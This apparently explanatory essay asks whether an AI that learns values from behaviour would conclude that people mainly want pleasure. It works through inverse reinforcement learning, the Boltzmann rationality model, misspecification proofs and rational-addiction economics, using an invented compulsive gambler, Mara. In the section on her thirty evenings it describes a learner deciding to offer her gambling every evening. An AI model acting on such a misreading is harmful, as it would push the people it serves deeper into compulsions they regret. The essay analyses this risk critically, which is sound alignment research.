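# Would an AI that learns values from behavior conclude that people mainly want pleasure?

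## The two inferences that lead from compulsive use to hedonism

A value learner is an AI system that estimates what people want from evidence such as their choices, then acts on the estimate. Researchers turned to this idea because people's wants are very hard to specify precisely enough for a machine to pursue. For example, an instruction to reach the airport quickly omits that the car shouldn't hit pedestrians or make the passenger sick. It may be easier to let the machine watch people drive and work out what they care about.

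The best-known technique for learning values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, and the machine looks for behavior that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it. That function is the learner's estimate of how much a person values each outcome or action. Suppose a driver always slows down near schools. A reward function with a heavy penalty for speeding past a school predicts the braking, and one without the penalty doesn't, so the learner shifts toward the first. The learner has to infer the penalty from the braking because, as the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on the method's pitfalls, nobody ever observes the reward function itself.

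The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines, including ones much more powerful than any person, to learn human values. Cruder methods of the same kind are already in use. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of social networks, which use a person's past behavior to choose which stories and advertisements to show them next. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that many papers on such recommender systems assume the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

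### Why learn from behavior at all

One attraction of learning values from behavior is the amount of data available. Most supervised machine learning needs people to label examples for each task, whereas a value learner could potentially use any record of human behavior. Steinhardt and Evans mention Facebook's logs, which contain trillions of data points, as well as YouTube videos, history books and literature.

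The other attraction is that choices are harder to fake than statements. Someone can falsely tell a pollster that she loves opera and lose nothing, but to buy a season ticket she has to pay for it. People do shade their answers in surveys. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, which people mostly complete without an interviewer, typically finds more gambling problems than face-to-face surveys do. The Commission, which regulates gambling there, attributes a good part of the gap to people reporting lower scores when an interviewer is involved.

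Both attractions are weaker than they look. Steinhardt and Evans note that the logs cover little besides online life. A company may have a record of a student reading course notes every evening but no record of the exam or job the reading was for. Most of the data also consist of short snapshots of many people, while a learner would need a long history of one person. Cost is good evidence that people aren't pretending to want something, but much weaker evidence that they aren't making a mistake. If a gambler loses the month's rent in an evening, a learner that measures desire by cost will put gambling near the top of what she wants.

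### Four kinds of compulsive use

Gambling, drug use, eating junk food and scrolling through personalized social media feeds all expose this weak point. A significant number of people do each of these more than they say they want to.

SAMHSA (2026), the United States agency for substance use and mental health, estimates that 26.0 million Americans aged 12 or older, about 9% of that age group, had a drug use disorder in 2025. The estimate is based on self-reports from more than 60,000 people. The United Nations (2026) estimates that 63 million people worldwide have a drug use disorder and that 331 million used drugs in 2024, so roughly four users in five have no disorder.

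The Gambling Commission uses the Problem Gambling Severity Index, nine questions with a total score from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more means that the person has suffered harm from gambling and may have lost control of it. In 2025, 2.4% of adults in Great Britain, about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more. Among those who had gambled in the past year, the share was 4.0%.

The figures for food and social media are less certain, because researchers still disagree about whether compulsive use of either is a disorder. *Ultra‐processed food addiction in a nationally representative sample of older adults* (Loch, Kirch and colleagues, 2025) applied the criteria for substance use disorder to foods like chocolate, fries and pizza, and found that 12.4% of Americans aged 50 to 80 met the threshold in July 2022. Ultra-processed food addiction is not an official diagnosis, and *Validating CRAVED*, a paper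 on a shorter questionnaire for it, acknowledges continuing controversy over whether it exists. Problematic social media use has no entry of its own in either of the main diagnostic manuals, but international surveys suggest that about one adolescent in ten meets the working criteria, according to *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents*.

These questionnaires collect information that a value learner will often lack. One item on the food scale is about trying and failing to cut down, and 23.5% of the women and 15.6% of the men in the survey by Loch and colleagues said this happened to them at least two or three times a week. Another item is about getting less enjoyment than before from the same amount of food. Similarly, a person can score 8 on the gambling index at any level of play, though heavy gamblers are more likely to. Trouble,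 distress and failed attempts to stop distinguish compulsive gambling or eating from the merely heavy kind, and a log of bets or purchases shows the quantity but very little of the rest.

### Mara

One invented example can stand for all four behaviors. Mara gambles online on 20 of 30 evenings, regrets it, and then signs up for self-exclusion, a formal request that gambling companies turn her away for a fixed period.

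Gambling online, as Mara does, is common. In a Gambling Commission survey, 16% of adults in Great Britain had done so in the previous four weeks, not counting people who only entered lottery draws. A learner that sees only Mara's bets sees 20 evenings when she gambled and 10 when she didn't. If it also sees her regret and the sign-up, the evidence conflicts, and the learner needs some way to decide which part reflects what she wants.

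An AI that learns values from behavior would have to make two inferences to get from compulsive use to the conclusion that people mainly want pleasure. If Mara keeps gambling, the AI would first have to infer that she prefers gambling, and then that what she prefers is pleasure. These inferences need different evidence and fail for different reasons.

### From "she keeps gambling" to "she prefers gambling"

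The most direct way to close the first gap is revealed preference, the assumption that people prefer what they choose. The idea comes from economics, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1948, calling it the most explicit of the many attempts to infer human preferences from conduct. Mara gambled on 20 evenings when she could have done something else, so by this assumption she preferred gambling on those evenings. Her regret doesn't count against this, because regret is a feeling and the method considers only choices.

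This inference is not obviously silly. Most people who gamble seem content with it. In a Gambling Commission survey, 78% of gamblers had a positive or neutral view of their own gambling, so a learner that treated every bet as a lapse would be wrong about most of the people it watched. Even people in difficulty give mixed accounts. SAMHSA asked people who believed they needed treatment for drug or alcohol use, but had not received it, why not. The most common answer, at 82.5%, was that they thought they should have been able to handle it on their own, but 68.4% said they weren't ready to stop or cut back. People in this second group believe they need help and also, in some sense, still want to use.

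Revealed preference leaves out the possibility that people choose badly by their own standards. To allow for this, a learner needs a rationality model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce choices, including which errors the person makes. Revealed preference is the limiting case with no errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes rational behavior as the central assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning. In practice, researchers usually relax this assumption by modeling people as making random errors, so that they mostly choose the better option but sometimes don't.

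Random slips can't account for much of what people do, though. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Random error wouldn't produce daily smoking for years, so a learner that models only random error will read the smoking as a preference for smoking. Forgetting can also mislead a learner. Steinhardt and Evans imagine one that infers goals from a person's keystrokes on a laptop. The person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. If the learner's rationality model doesn't include forgetting, it may infer that the person intends to reset passwords over and over.

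So the same 20 evenings can support two quite different reward functions, depending on what we assume about Mara's errors. If we assume she errs only at random, we infer that she values gambling highly, but if we assume she gives too much weight to whatever is in front of her at nine in the evening, we may infer that she values it much less than a quiet night in.

Predictive accuracy sometimes reveals which assumption is better, but it can help very little. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a dull task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person simply enjoys dull tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. If designers reward a learner only for predicting what Mara does next, "she likes gambling" is an adequate theory.

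### From "she prefers gambling" to "she wants pleasure"

Even if we accept the first inference, that Mara does prefer gambling, the learner's reward function gives an evening of it a high number. That number measures how much she wants the evening, not why, so it doesn't show that she wants pleasure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, which a utility number alone leaves out.

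Gamblers give mixed reasons for gambling. In the Gambling Commission's survey, the most common was the chance of winning big money (84%), followed by fun (69%), making money (57%) and excitement (53%). Fun and excitement are about how gambling feels, while the other two are about money. Presenting the United Nations figures on drug use, the research chief Chloé Carpentier said that men mostly start using drugs for sensation and under pressure from peers, while women mostly start to medicate themselves for pain, and also for mental health problems. Sensation and pain relief both fit the idea that people seek good feelings and the end of bad ones. Peer pressure fits it less well, unless people give in to their friends only to enjoy approval or to avoid the discomfort of refusing.

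A learner could therefore make the first inference without making the second. To predict Mara's thirty-first evening, it needs only a number for gambling. To conclude that she wants pleasure, it would have to find that pleasant feeling alone explains her taste for gambling and everything else she chooses, including her job and friendships. A month of bets can't establish that, because it covers only her gambling.

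The difference would affect what the learner did next. A system that believed Mara prefers gambling would make gambling easier for her to reach. A system that believed she wants pleasure would treat gambling as only one source of it, and might offer her a drug she had never tried if it expected the drug to feel better.

Blocking the first inference doesn't block the second, either. Suppose a learner classes Mara's gambling as a mistake because the evenings left her feeling worse than a film would have. It has rejected "she prefers gambling" but assumed that she was after good feeling. The two inferences therefore need separate treatment. The sections up to the one on reflective endorsement deal with the first, and the second half deals with pleasure.

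### Two claims called hedonism

The claim that people mainly want pleasure is close to psychological hedonism, the very old philosophical view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. If this view is true, a woman who nurses a sick parent for years ultimately does so for the satisfaction it brings her or to escape the guilt of leaving. Psychological hedonism is easy to confuse with hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, whatever that person wants.

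Psychological hedonism and hedonism about well-being could each be true without the other. Perhaps the woman wants her parent's comfort for its own sake, and would want it even if it brought her no satisfaction, but how well her own life goes depends only on how it feels to her. Then hedonism about well-being is true and psychological hedonism is false. Or perhaps people pursue only pleasure and are foolish to, because knowledge or friendship would improve their lives even when it didn't please them.

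A learner of preferences could at most infer the psychological claim. It observes what people choose and estimates what they want, and psychological hedonism is a hypothesis about what they want. The word "mainly" makes this hypothesis weaker than the philosophers' version, and more plausible. No record of choices, however long, can show that people benefit from getting what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related objection that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

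A learner can still end up acting as if the well-being claim were true. Suppose a designer thinks people benefit from getting whatever they want, and builds a learner to give them that. If the learner infers that people want only pleasure, it will treat pleasure as the only thing worth providing, even though it only estimated what people want and the designer only decided to give it to them.

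## How a noisily rational learner reads compulsive use

Researchers call the rationality model with random errors the noisily rational model, or the Boltzmann model, after a physics formula with the same form. Unlike revealed preference, it allows for Mara making mistakes, but that doesn't help her much.

### From choices to a reward function

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first formal treatment of the method, assumed that the person being observed behaves optimally. This is a problem because people err, and because many different reward functions make the same behavior optimal, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing among them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) addressed both problems by having the learner assign probabilities to many candidate reward functions and update them as it observes the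 person.

The learner starts with a list of observations, each recording a situation and what the person did in it. Mara's situation is the same every evening (she's free and the gambling site is open), so her 30 entries differ only in whether she gambled.

Next comes the likelihood, which is how probable those observations would be if a given candidate were her real reward function. This is where the rationality model enters:

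probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(α × value of the option)

The value of an option is the reward it brings now plus the reward the person can expect to follow from it. ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner computes the right-hand side for every option, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Ramachandran and Amir describe α, which other writers often call β, as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. If α is 0, the person picks at random and her choices carry no information. As α grows, she takes the best option almost every time, and the model approaches revealed preference. With only two options, the odds of choosing the first over the second are exp(α × (value of the first − value of the second)).

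The learner also needs a prior, its belief about the reward function before it observes any behavior. A designer who knows nothing about the reward function can treat all reward functions within some range as equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir suggest other priors for special cases, such as tasks in which most situations bring almost no reward and one goal brings a lot.

Finally, the learner applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the learner's belief after watching the behavior.

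### Mara's thirty evenings

Mara gambled on 20 evenings and didn't on 10, so the odds are 2 to 1. The learner solves exp(α × gap) = 2 for the gap. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so α × gap must be about 0.69. If α is 0.69, the gap is about 1, and the learner infers that an evening of gambling is worth about 1 unit more to her than an evening without it.

That is only the best-fitting answer, and the full calculation gives a probability for each possible answer. Suppose the learner considers three: gambling is worth 1 unit more to Mara than not gambling, the same, or 1 unit less. She would then gamble on about two thirds, half or one third of evenings, respectively. If gambling is worth more to her, her actual month is about 5.5 times as probable as it would be if the two were equal, and about 1,000 times as probable as it would be if gambling were worth less. A learner that started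 out considering the three answers equally likely ends up about 84% sure that she values gambling more and less than 0.1% sure that she values it less.

A skeptical prior hardly changes this. If the learner began 90% sure that gambling was the worse option for her, and split the other 10% evenly among the remaining possibilities, it would finish 83% sure that gambling was better and 1.5% sure that it was worse. More data doesn't help either. After three months at the same rate, the evidence would favor "worth 1 more" over "worth 1 less" by about a billion to 1.

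Mara's regret has no effect on what the learner infers, as under revealed preference, because the learner multiplies together only the probabilities of 30 actions. Her self-exclusion has no effect either, because signing up for it isn't one of the two options the learner counts.

The order of the evenings also makes no difference. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's way of choosing doesn't change with time or with what happened earlier. So a woman who gambles for the first 20 evenings of a month and then quits gets the same estimate as one who gambles two evenings in three all month. A gambler who goes back to recover last night's losses also breaks the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the Boltzmann model for a person who is still finding out what she likes, but notes that it isn't a model of learning and has to add a separate assumption about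 how her estimates improve.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner unsure of the reward function does best, on average, by acting on the mean of its posterior. With the three candidates above, the mean gap is about 0.84 in favor of gambling, so the learner's best plan for Mara is to gamble every evening. A system built to help her would offer her gambling on the ten evenings when she currently does something else, because the model treats those evenings as mistakes.

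### Errors that always point the same way

Under the Boltzmann formula, the better option has the higher probability for any positive α, so noise can move Mara's choices toward an even split but not past it. If gambling were worth 1 unit less to her than the alternative, the model would predict about 10 evenings of gambling in a month, and she would reach 20 or more by chance about once in 5,000 months. So the learner infers that she prefers to gamble, just as it would infer that a daily smoker prefers to smoke.

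A noisily rational learner treats people's mistakes as random, so it expects them to average out over many observations. An urge that arrives at nine every evening is a consistent error, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms heavy. More observations of it make the learner more certain of a wrong estimate of what the person values.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner using the Boltzmann model is sure to identify the best actions if and only if the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. Misspecification means that the learner has the wrong rationality model. The person's choices don't otherwise have to follow the Boltzmann formula, so someone who eats well on most days and badly on some poses no difficulty. But Mara meets the condition only if gambling is what she wants. If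 gambling is a mistake, she makes it more often than not, and the learner is no longer guaranteed to identify the best action. Her choices alone don't reveal which case she is in, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann formalized in a proof.

### A strong preference or a careless chooser

Setting α to 0.69 makes the arithmetic easy, but Mara's behavior that month doesn't determine the value. Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge in a footnote that they treat α as fixed for simplicity. A learner could try to estimate α along with the gap, but the odds depend only on their product.

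| α | Inferred gap in favor of gambling | What kind of person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.1 units | A careful chooser with a slight preference |
| 0.69 | 1 unit | Somewhere between |
| 0.069 | 10 units | A careless chooser with a strong preference |

All three rows predict 20 evenings out of 30. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that choice data identify only the product of α and the scale of the rewards, so any claim about the right α is meaningless until someone fixes the scale.

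Measuring value in something countable fixes the scale. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with tokens in economic games. For Mara, the natural unit is money. Suppose she picks the cheaper of two identical train tickets, £1 apart, nine times out of ten. Odds of 9 to 1 give an α of about 2.2 per pound. Dividing 0.69 by 2.2, the learner concludes that an evening of gambling is worth about 32 pence more to her than an evening without it.

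This number is much less alarming, but it depends on Mara being as careful on a gambling site at night as she is at a ticket machine. If she is ten times as careless there, the figure rises to about £3.15. The size matters when the learner has to weigh gambling against something else she values, like sleep or the rent. The direction doesn't depend on α. Skalse and Abate proved in the same 2022 paper that a Boltzmann learner with the wrong α still ranks all courses of action correctly, if the person really is noisily rational. So fitting α won't correct the learner's reading of Mara, because no positive value turns 20 evenings out of 30 into evidence against gambling.

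### Simulated people with known biases

By 2021 researchers had been using the Boltzmann model for well over a decade, but it wasn't obvious how much error it caused when people's mistakes weren't random. This is hard to test on real people because nobody knows their true reward functions. So for *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people, gave each one a reward function and a bias, and checked whether a learner could recover the reward function from the behavior.

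The main tests used 20 small, randomly generated worlds. Each had ten situations and two possible actions, and each action led by chance to one of two next situations. Three situations carried rewards, each at one of four levels, which made 64 candidate reward functions. The learner received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and did the full Bayesian calculation. The score measured how much probability the learner gave the true reward function. The simulated people departed from perfect rationality in eight ways, including Boltzmann noise, short-sightedness, undue optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance.

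A learner with the correct model of the bias did reasonably well. A learner that treated everyone as noisily rational, with α set at 10, did far worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its prior. With 64 equally likely candidates, the prior gives the truth a 1 in 64 chance, and the learner with the wrong model could give it less than that after observing a person.

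A simulation on a small grid of ice, holes and two rewards shows how this happens. The simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a small reward nearby without considering the larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner assumes that she considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one. Mara's case is similar if she has a present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to whatever happens now.

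In the same experiments, a learner that got the type of bias right but its strength wrong often still did much better than one that treated the bias as random noise. A learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. For seven of the eight biases, at a suitable strength, a learner with the correct model learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

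In a driving simulation, for instance, a driver merging into another lane could put any of four weights on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the weight, so the learner gained only 0.004 on a scale where identifying the weight for certain would score about 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on the weight, and the learner gained 0.696. So a person's lapses can be informative if the learner knows what kind they are, which the experimenters told it in these tests.

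### How wrong the model can be

Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the right model with a badly wrong one. No model of people will be exactly right, so a more practical question is whether a slightly wrong model does only slight harm.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, gave a fairly hopeful answer. They proved that one can invent a person whose behavior differs only slightly from the learner's model, yet whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong, but this person is contrived, with biases at exactly the actions that the learner happened to record. They also proved that the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, as long as behavior responds smoothly to reward. Roughly, this requires that making an option more rewarding never turns a person away from it. In their experiments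 on grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward, both with simulated biases and with recordings of real players.

Skalse and Abate are much less hopeful. They showed in 2022 that the Boltzmann model isn't safe against a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a person values a later reward less than an immediate one. That result required the learner to find exactly the right best actions, so it left open whether a nearly correct discount rate would be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that it wouldn't be. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every way of behaving identically. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee a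 distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated.

Suppose the learner assumes that Mara values a reward tomorrow at 99% of the same reward today. Consider changing her reward function to add 99 units when she opens the gambling site and subtract 100 units a day later. Under the learner's assumption the two changes cancel, because 99% of 100 is 99. So the learner can't distinguish the reward function with these changes from the one without them, and it may settle on either. But if Mara actually values tomorrow's reward at 95%, the later loss counts for only 95 units, and the changes make opening the site worth 4 extra units to her. If both changes were 100 times larger, the extra would be 400.

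The theorem shows only that the learner has no guarantee, which leaves open how realistic the danger is. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the bad cases, if the designer can be sure the true one is still among them. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real data rarely provide, and don't establish when their smoothness condition holds. They advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously to find out what people want, and perhaps combining it with other kinds of data.

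In a later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite the simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan as confirmation that wrong models cause large errors and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Their companion paper on people who don't discount at a constant rate, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, shows that behavior may not reveal enough to identify the right course of action, even if the learner has the right model.

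The disagreement hardly matters for Mara, because the hopeful result is reassuring only when the Boltzmann model's error is small. If gambling is her mistake, the error is large, since the model predicts about 10 evenings of gambling and she has 20.

### Why researchers still use it

The Boltzmann model remains in use despite these problems partly because the computation is manageable. Adding up the probabilities of every possible reward function is usually infeasible, but Ramachandran and Amir's method compares only two candidates at a time, so the total cancels out. They proved that with a uniform prior, and rewards within a suitable range, the computation stays feasible as the problem grows. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses what it calls the standard Boltzmann rationality model.

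The formula also has theoretical support. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* shows that it is the only consistent rule if preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, better options are more likely to be chosen, and the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The last condition is easy to break. Suppose Mara's 20 gambling evenings are split evenly between two nearly identical sites, and she spends 10 other evenings not gambling. If the learner lists the sites as separate options, each of the three options has 10 evenings, so it infers that all three are worth the same to her. Her inferred preference for gambling drops from 1 unit to zero only because the sites were listed separately. The usual remedy is to group similar options before applying the formula.

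The model does well on narrow tasks. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it predicted human actions accurately, and notes that it can learn from incomplete and imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed a close relative of the model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare how well several methods matched the routes that drivers took. Assuming that drivers minimize travel time scored 72.4%, Ramachandran and Amir's model 77.3% and the method of Ziebart and colleagues 78.8%. Drivers know their roads and find out quickly when they've taken a bad one, so it's plausible that most of their errors really are close to random, but the gain over the travel-time assumption is still only a few points.

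Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, uses the same formula. People compare pairs of answers, and the system looks for a reward function under which the answers they chose are more probable than the ones they rejected. If people choose one answer over another in two thirds of the comparisons, the arithmetic is the same as for Mara's month.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that the usual fixed α treats every departure from people's real preferences as uniform noise, when some departures are systematic biases. It proposes varying α so that judgments likely to be biased count for less. Suppose the designer suspects that Mara's evening choices are biased and cuts α for them to a tenth of its usual value. Among the same three candidates, the evidence for "worth 1 more" over "worth 1 less" falls from about 1,000:1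 to about 2:1. With α at zero, the learner would ignore her evening choices, but at any value above zero they would still count in favor of gambling.

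## Addiction as rational choice

The noisily rational learner doesn't use the order of Mara's evenings, so it can't represent the familiar fact that using something addictive now makes a person want it more later. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy built a theory on this fact in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), yet their theory attributes even fewer mistakes to addicts than the Boltzmann model does. They claimed that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational. In their theory, the addict foresees how today's use will affect the rest of her life and follows the plan that is best by her own unchanging preferences.

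A designer could replace the Boltzmann formula with this theory as the learner's rationality model. If the theory is right, Mara prefers to gamble, however she feels about it the next morning.

### A stock of past use

Economists use the word utility for roughly what a reward function measures. In the theory, utility at any moment depends on three things:

utility now = u(y, c, S)

Here c is how much of the addictive good the person consumes, y is everything else she buys, and S is a stock that her past consumption has built up. Use adds to the stock, and the effects of old use wear off at a rate δ:

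change in S = c − δS

Suppose Mara gambles 20 evenings a month and half of her stock wears off each month. The stock settles at 40 units, where the 20 she adds each month replace the 20 that wear off.

The consumer plans her consumption to maximize total utility over her lifetime, discounting later utility at a constant rate σ and staying within her budget. The budget includes lost earnings, since the stock of past consumption can affect how well she works. Becker and Murphy's example is heavy drinking, which costs an airline pilot more than a janitor.

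When the good is harmful, a larger stock has two effects. One is tolerance, meaning that the same evening of gambling satisfies her less than it used to. The other is reinforcement, meaning that the difference between gambling and not gambling grows. Some invented numbers show how both can happen together:

| Gambling history | Utility of gambling tonight | Utility of a quiet evening | Gain from gambling tonight | Later harm from gambling tonight | Better choice |
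|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Quiet evening |
| Heavy | 2 | −3 | 5 | 4 | Gambling |

Becker and Murphy define the full price of gambling as its market price plus the money value of the harm it does later. A rational addict takes all of this into account, and if she has gambled heavily in the past, she is still better off gambling.

Reinforcement alone doesn't make someone an addict in this theory, because the later harm from each evening also tends to grow with the stock. (The table holds it at 4 to keep the arithmetic simple.) Becker and Murphy define a good as potentially addictive for a person if using more of it now leads her to use more later. They show that this happens only under a condition called adjacent complementarity:

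(σ + 2δ) × α_cs > −α_ss

The term α_cs measures how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of further use, and −α_ss measures how quickly the damage mounts as the stock grows. If Mara discounts the future at 2% a month and her stock wears off at 50% a month, the multiplier in brackets is 1.02, so the condition holds when the first term is about as large as the second. If the stock wears off at only 5% a month, the multiplier is 0.12 and the first term has to be more than eight times as large as the second, because each evening does damage for much longer. A higher discount rate lowers this requirement. If Mara discounts the future at 50% a month and her stock still wears off at 5%, the first term needs to be only about 1.7 times the second.

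In Becker and Murphy's model, impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions. But the condition for addiction doesn't depend on whether the stock of past consumption does harm or good, and they say people can also become addicted to jogging, music, work and religion.

### Relapse, quitting and binges

A steady state is a level of use that exactly replaces the stock that wears off. Suppose Mara has two, one at 5 evenings a month with a stock of 10 and one at 20 evenings with a stock of 40. Becker and Murphy show that if a good is addictive enough, a steady state like the lower one is unstable. With a stock of 11, Mara wants to gamble more than the 5.5 evenings that would keep it there, so the stock grows until she reaches 20 evenings a month. With a stock of 9, she wants to gamble less than 4.5 evenings, so the stock shrinks until she stops gambling. Few people stay near the lower steady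 state, which is how Becker and Murphy explain why cigarette and cocaine use tends to be either substantial or close to zero.

A temporary event can therefore have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy assume that stress can raise both the demand for an addictive good and the stock itself, citing soldiers who took heroin in Vietnam. Most stopped after coming home, but some had built up enough of a stock to continue. Similarly, one woman could end up gambling 20 evenings a month because she went through a divorce, while another with an identical reward function never gambles.

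If reinforcement is stronger still, a threshold replaces the unstable steady state. Just above the threshold, a person's best plan involves heavy use for a long time, and heavy use later makes heavy use now worthwhile. Just below it, her best plan is to stop, so she has little reason to use anything today. A slight price rise can put her below the threshold, and she then quits all at once, or "cold turkey". Quitting this way is painful, but she accepts a large short-run loss for a larger gain later. The theory implies that people must end their strongest addictions this way.

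Becker and Murphy also argue that people who try to quit and fail are looking for a method that makes quitting easier, and may have to try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging before they find one. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. On this reading, Mara's regret means she would stop if she found an easy enough way.

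The model needs a second stock to explain binges. For overeating, Becker and Murphy propose "eating capital", which makes food more appealing and fades quickly, and weight, which makes food less appealing and fades slowly. As a person eats more, her eating capital rises first, so she eats even more. Her weight eventually catches up and she starts to eat less. Her eating capital then falls, and she keeps dieting until her weight is low enough for the cycle to begin again.

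### The prediction about future prices

Economists can fit a new pattern of behavior by adding another stock to the theory, so the theory needs a test it could fail. The clearest test is Becker and Murphy's prediction that addicts will use less today if they expect the price to rise.

The table above shows why. A heavy history costs Mara 8 units on an evening when she gambles (10 falls to 2) but 11 units on an evening when she doesn't (8 falls to −3), so a large stock is less of a burden if she is going to gamble anyway. If the government announces a gambling tax for next year, Mara expects to gamble less by then, so whatever she adds to her stock tonight will hurt her more. She therefore cuts back as soon as she hears the news. An addict who ignored the future would not cut back until the tax arrived.

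Becker and Murphy already had some evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that the first Surgeon General's report on smoking, published in 1964, had reduced consumption per person by 34% after 11 years. The diseases it warned of were decades away for most smokers, so the drop shows that many of them cared about the distant future. It doesn't show that they cared enough, since a smoker who gave her future health half the weight it deserved might also have cut down.

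### Testing it on cigarettes

*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, working paper 1990, journal article 1994) tested the prediction with annual cigarette sales per person in the American states from 1955 to 1985. Most of the useful variation in price came from state taxes, which averaged about a fifth of the retail price and differed between states and over time. Because the data measure sales rather than smoking, the paper also had to correct for cigarettes smuggled in from low-tax states.

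In the simplest version of the theory, the stock is just last year's consumption. Working out the best plan then gives an equation that economists can estimate:

C(t) = θ × C(t−1) + βθ × C(t+1) + (effect of this year's price) + (other influences)

C(t) is consumption this year, and β is the discount factor, the weight people give to next year's utility relative to this year's. If θ is above zero, the good is addictive. If smokers ignore the future, the term for next year's consumption should be zero.

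A long-lasting fashion for smoking would raise consumption in several neighboring years, so the equation would make smoking look addictive even if nobody was addicted. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues used only the part of past and future consumption that they could predict from prices and taxes.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found that a permanent 10% rise in cigarette prices cut consumption by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. A 10% rise lasting a single year cut it by 3% that year and 1.5% the next. Consumption also fell by about 0.7% in the year before the rise, which is the most important result for the theory. That effect is small, but they strongly rejected the hypothesis that smokers ignore the future.

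The economist Frank Chaloupka ran a similar test on individuals, using a national health survey that recorded their smoking in three successive periods. Becker and colleagues report that he too found that past and future consumption both affected current smoking. A 10% price rise reduced smoking by 2% in the short run and 4.5% in the long run. Chaloupka also found that younger and less educated people behaved more short-sightedly.

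Estimates from the state data implied that smokers gave next year's utility only 31% to 64% of the weight of this year's. Becker and colleagues called these values implausibly low and suggested that smokers hadn't fully known what future prices would be. In a more general version of the model, where the stock of past smoking wears off gradually, future prices had essentially no effect of their own, though future consumption still did. That version also fitted about equally well with any discount factor they tried between 0.7 and 0.95, so thirty-one years of cigarette sales couldn't be used to distinguish a smoker who gives next year 70% weight from one who gives it 95%. This is a problem for a value learner, because Skalse and Abate proved that a learner with even a slightly wrong discount rate has no guarantee of a good estimate.

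### Addicted to milk

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) ran the same kind of test, using the standard equation, on Canadian consumption of milk, eggs and oranges, and got the implausible result that all three were rationally addictive.

They then ran the equation on simulated data to find out what was going wrong. False addictions were likely when consumption changed little from one year to the next, as it does for most staple foods, or when even a small part of the price variation was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices also produced them. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that researchers will often be unable to use data on consumption over time to distinguish rational addiction from consumption that simply changes slowly.

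Becker and colleagues' remedy works only if prices aren't themselves a response to smoking, and their own paper gives reasons to doubt this for cigarettes. They argue that tobacco companies had the power to set prices and apparently raised them in the 1980s because they expected smoking to keep falling. They also acknowledge that a state where few people smoke might raise its tax in response to public feeling. In either case, smoking and future prices could be linked even if no smoker had looked ahead.

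Individual households' shopping records have the same problem. The standard equation makes regular soda look rationally addictive, but it does the same for low-fat and skim milk.

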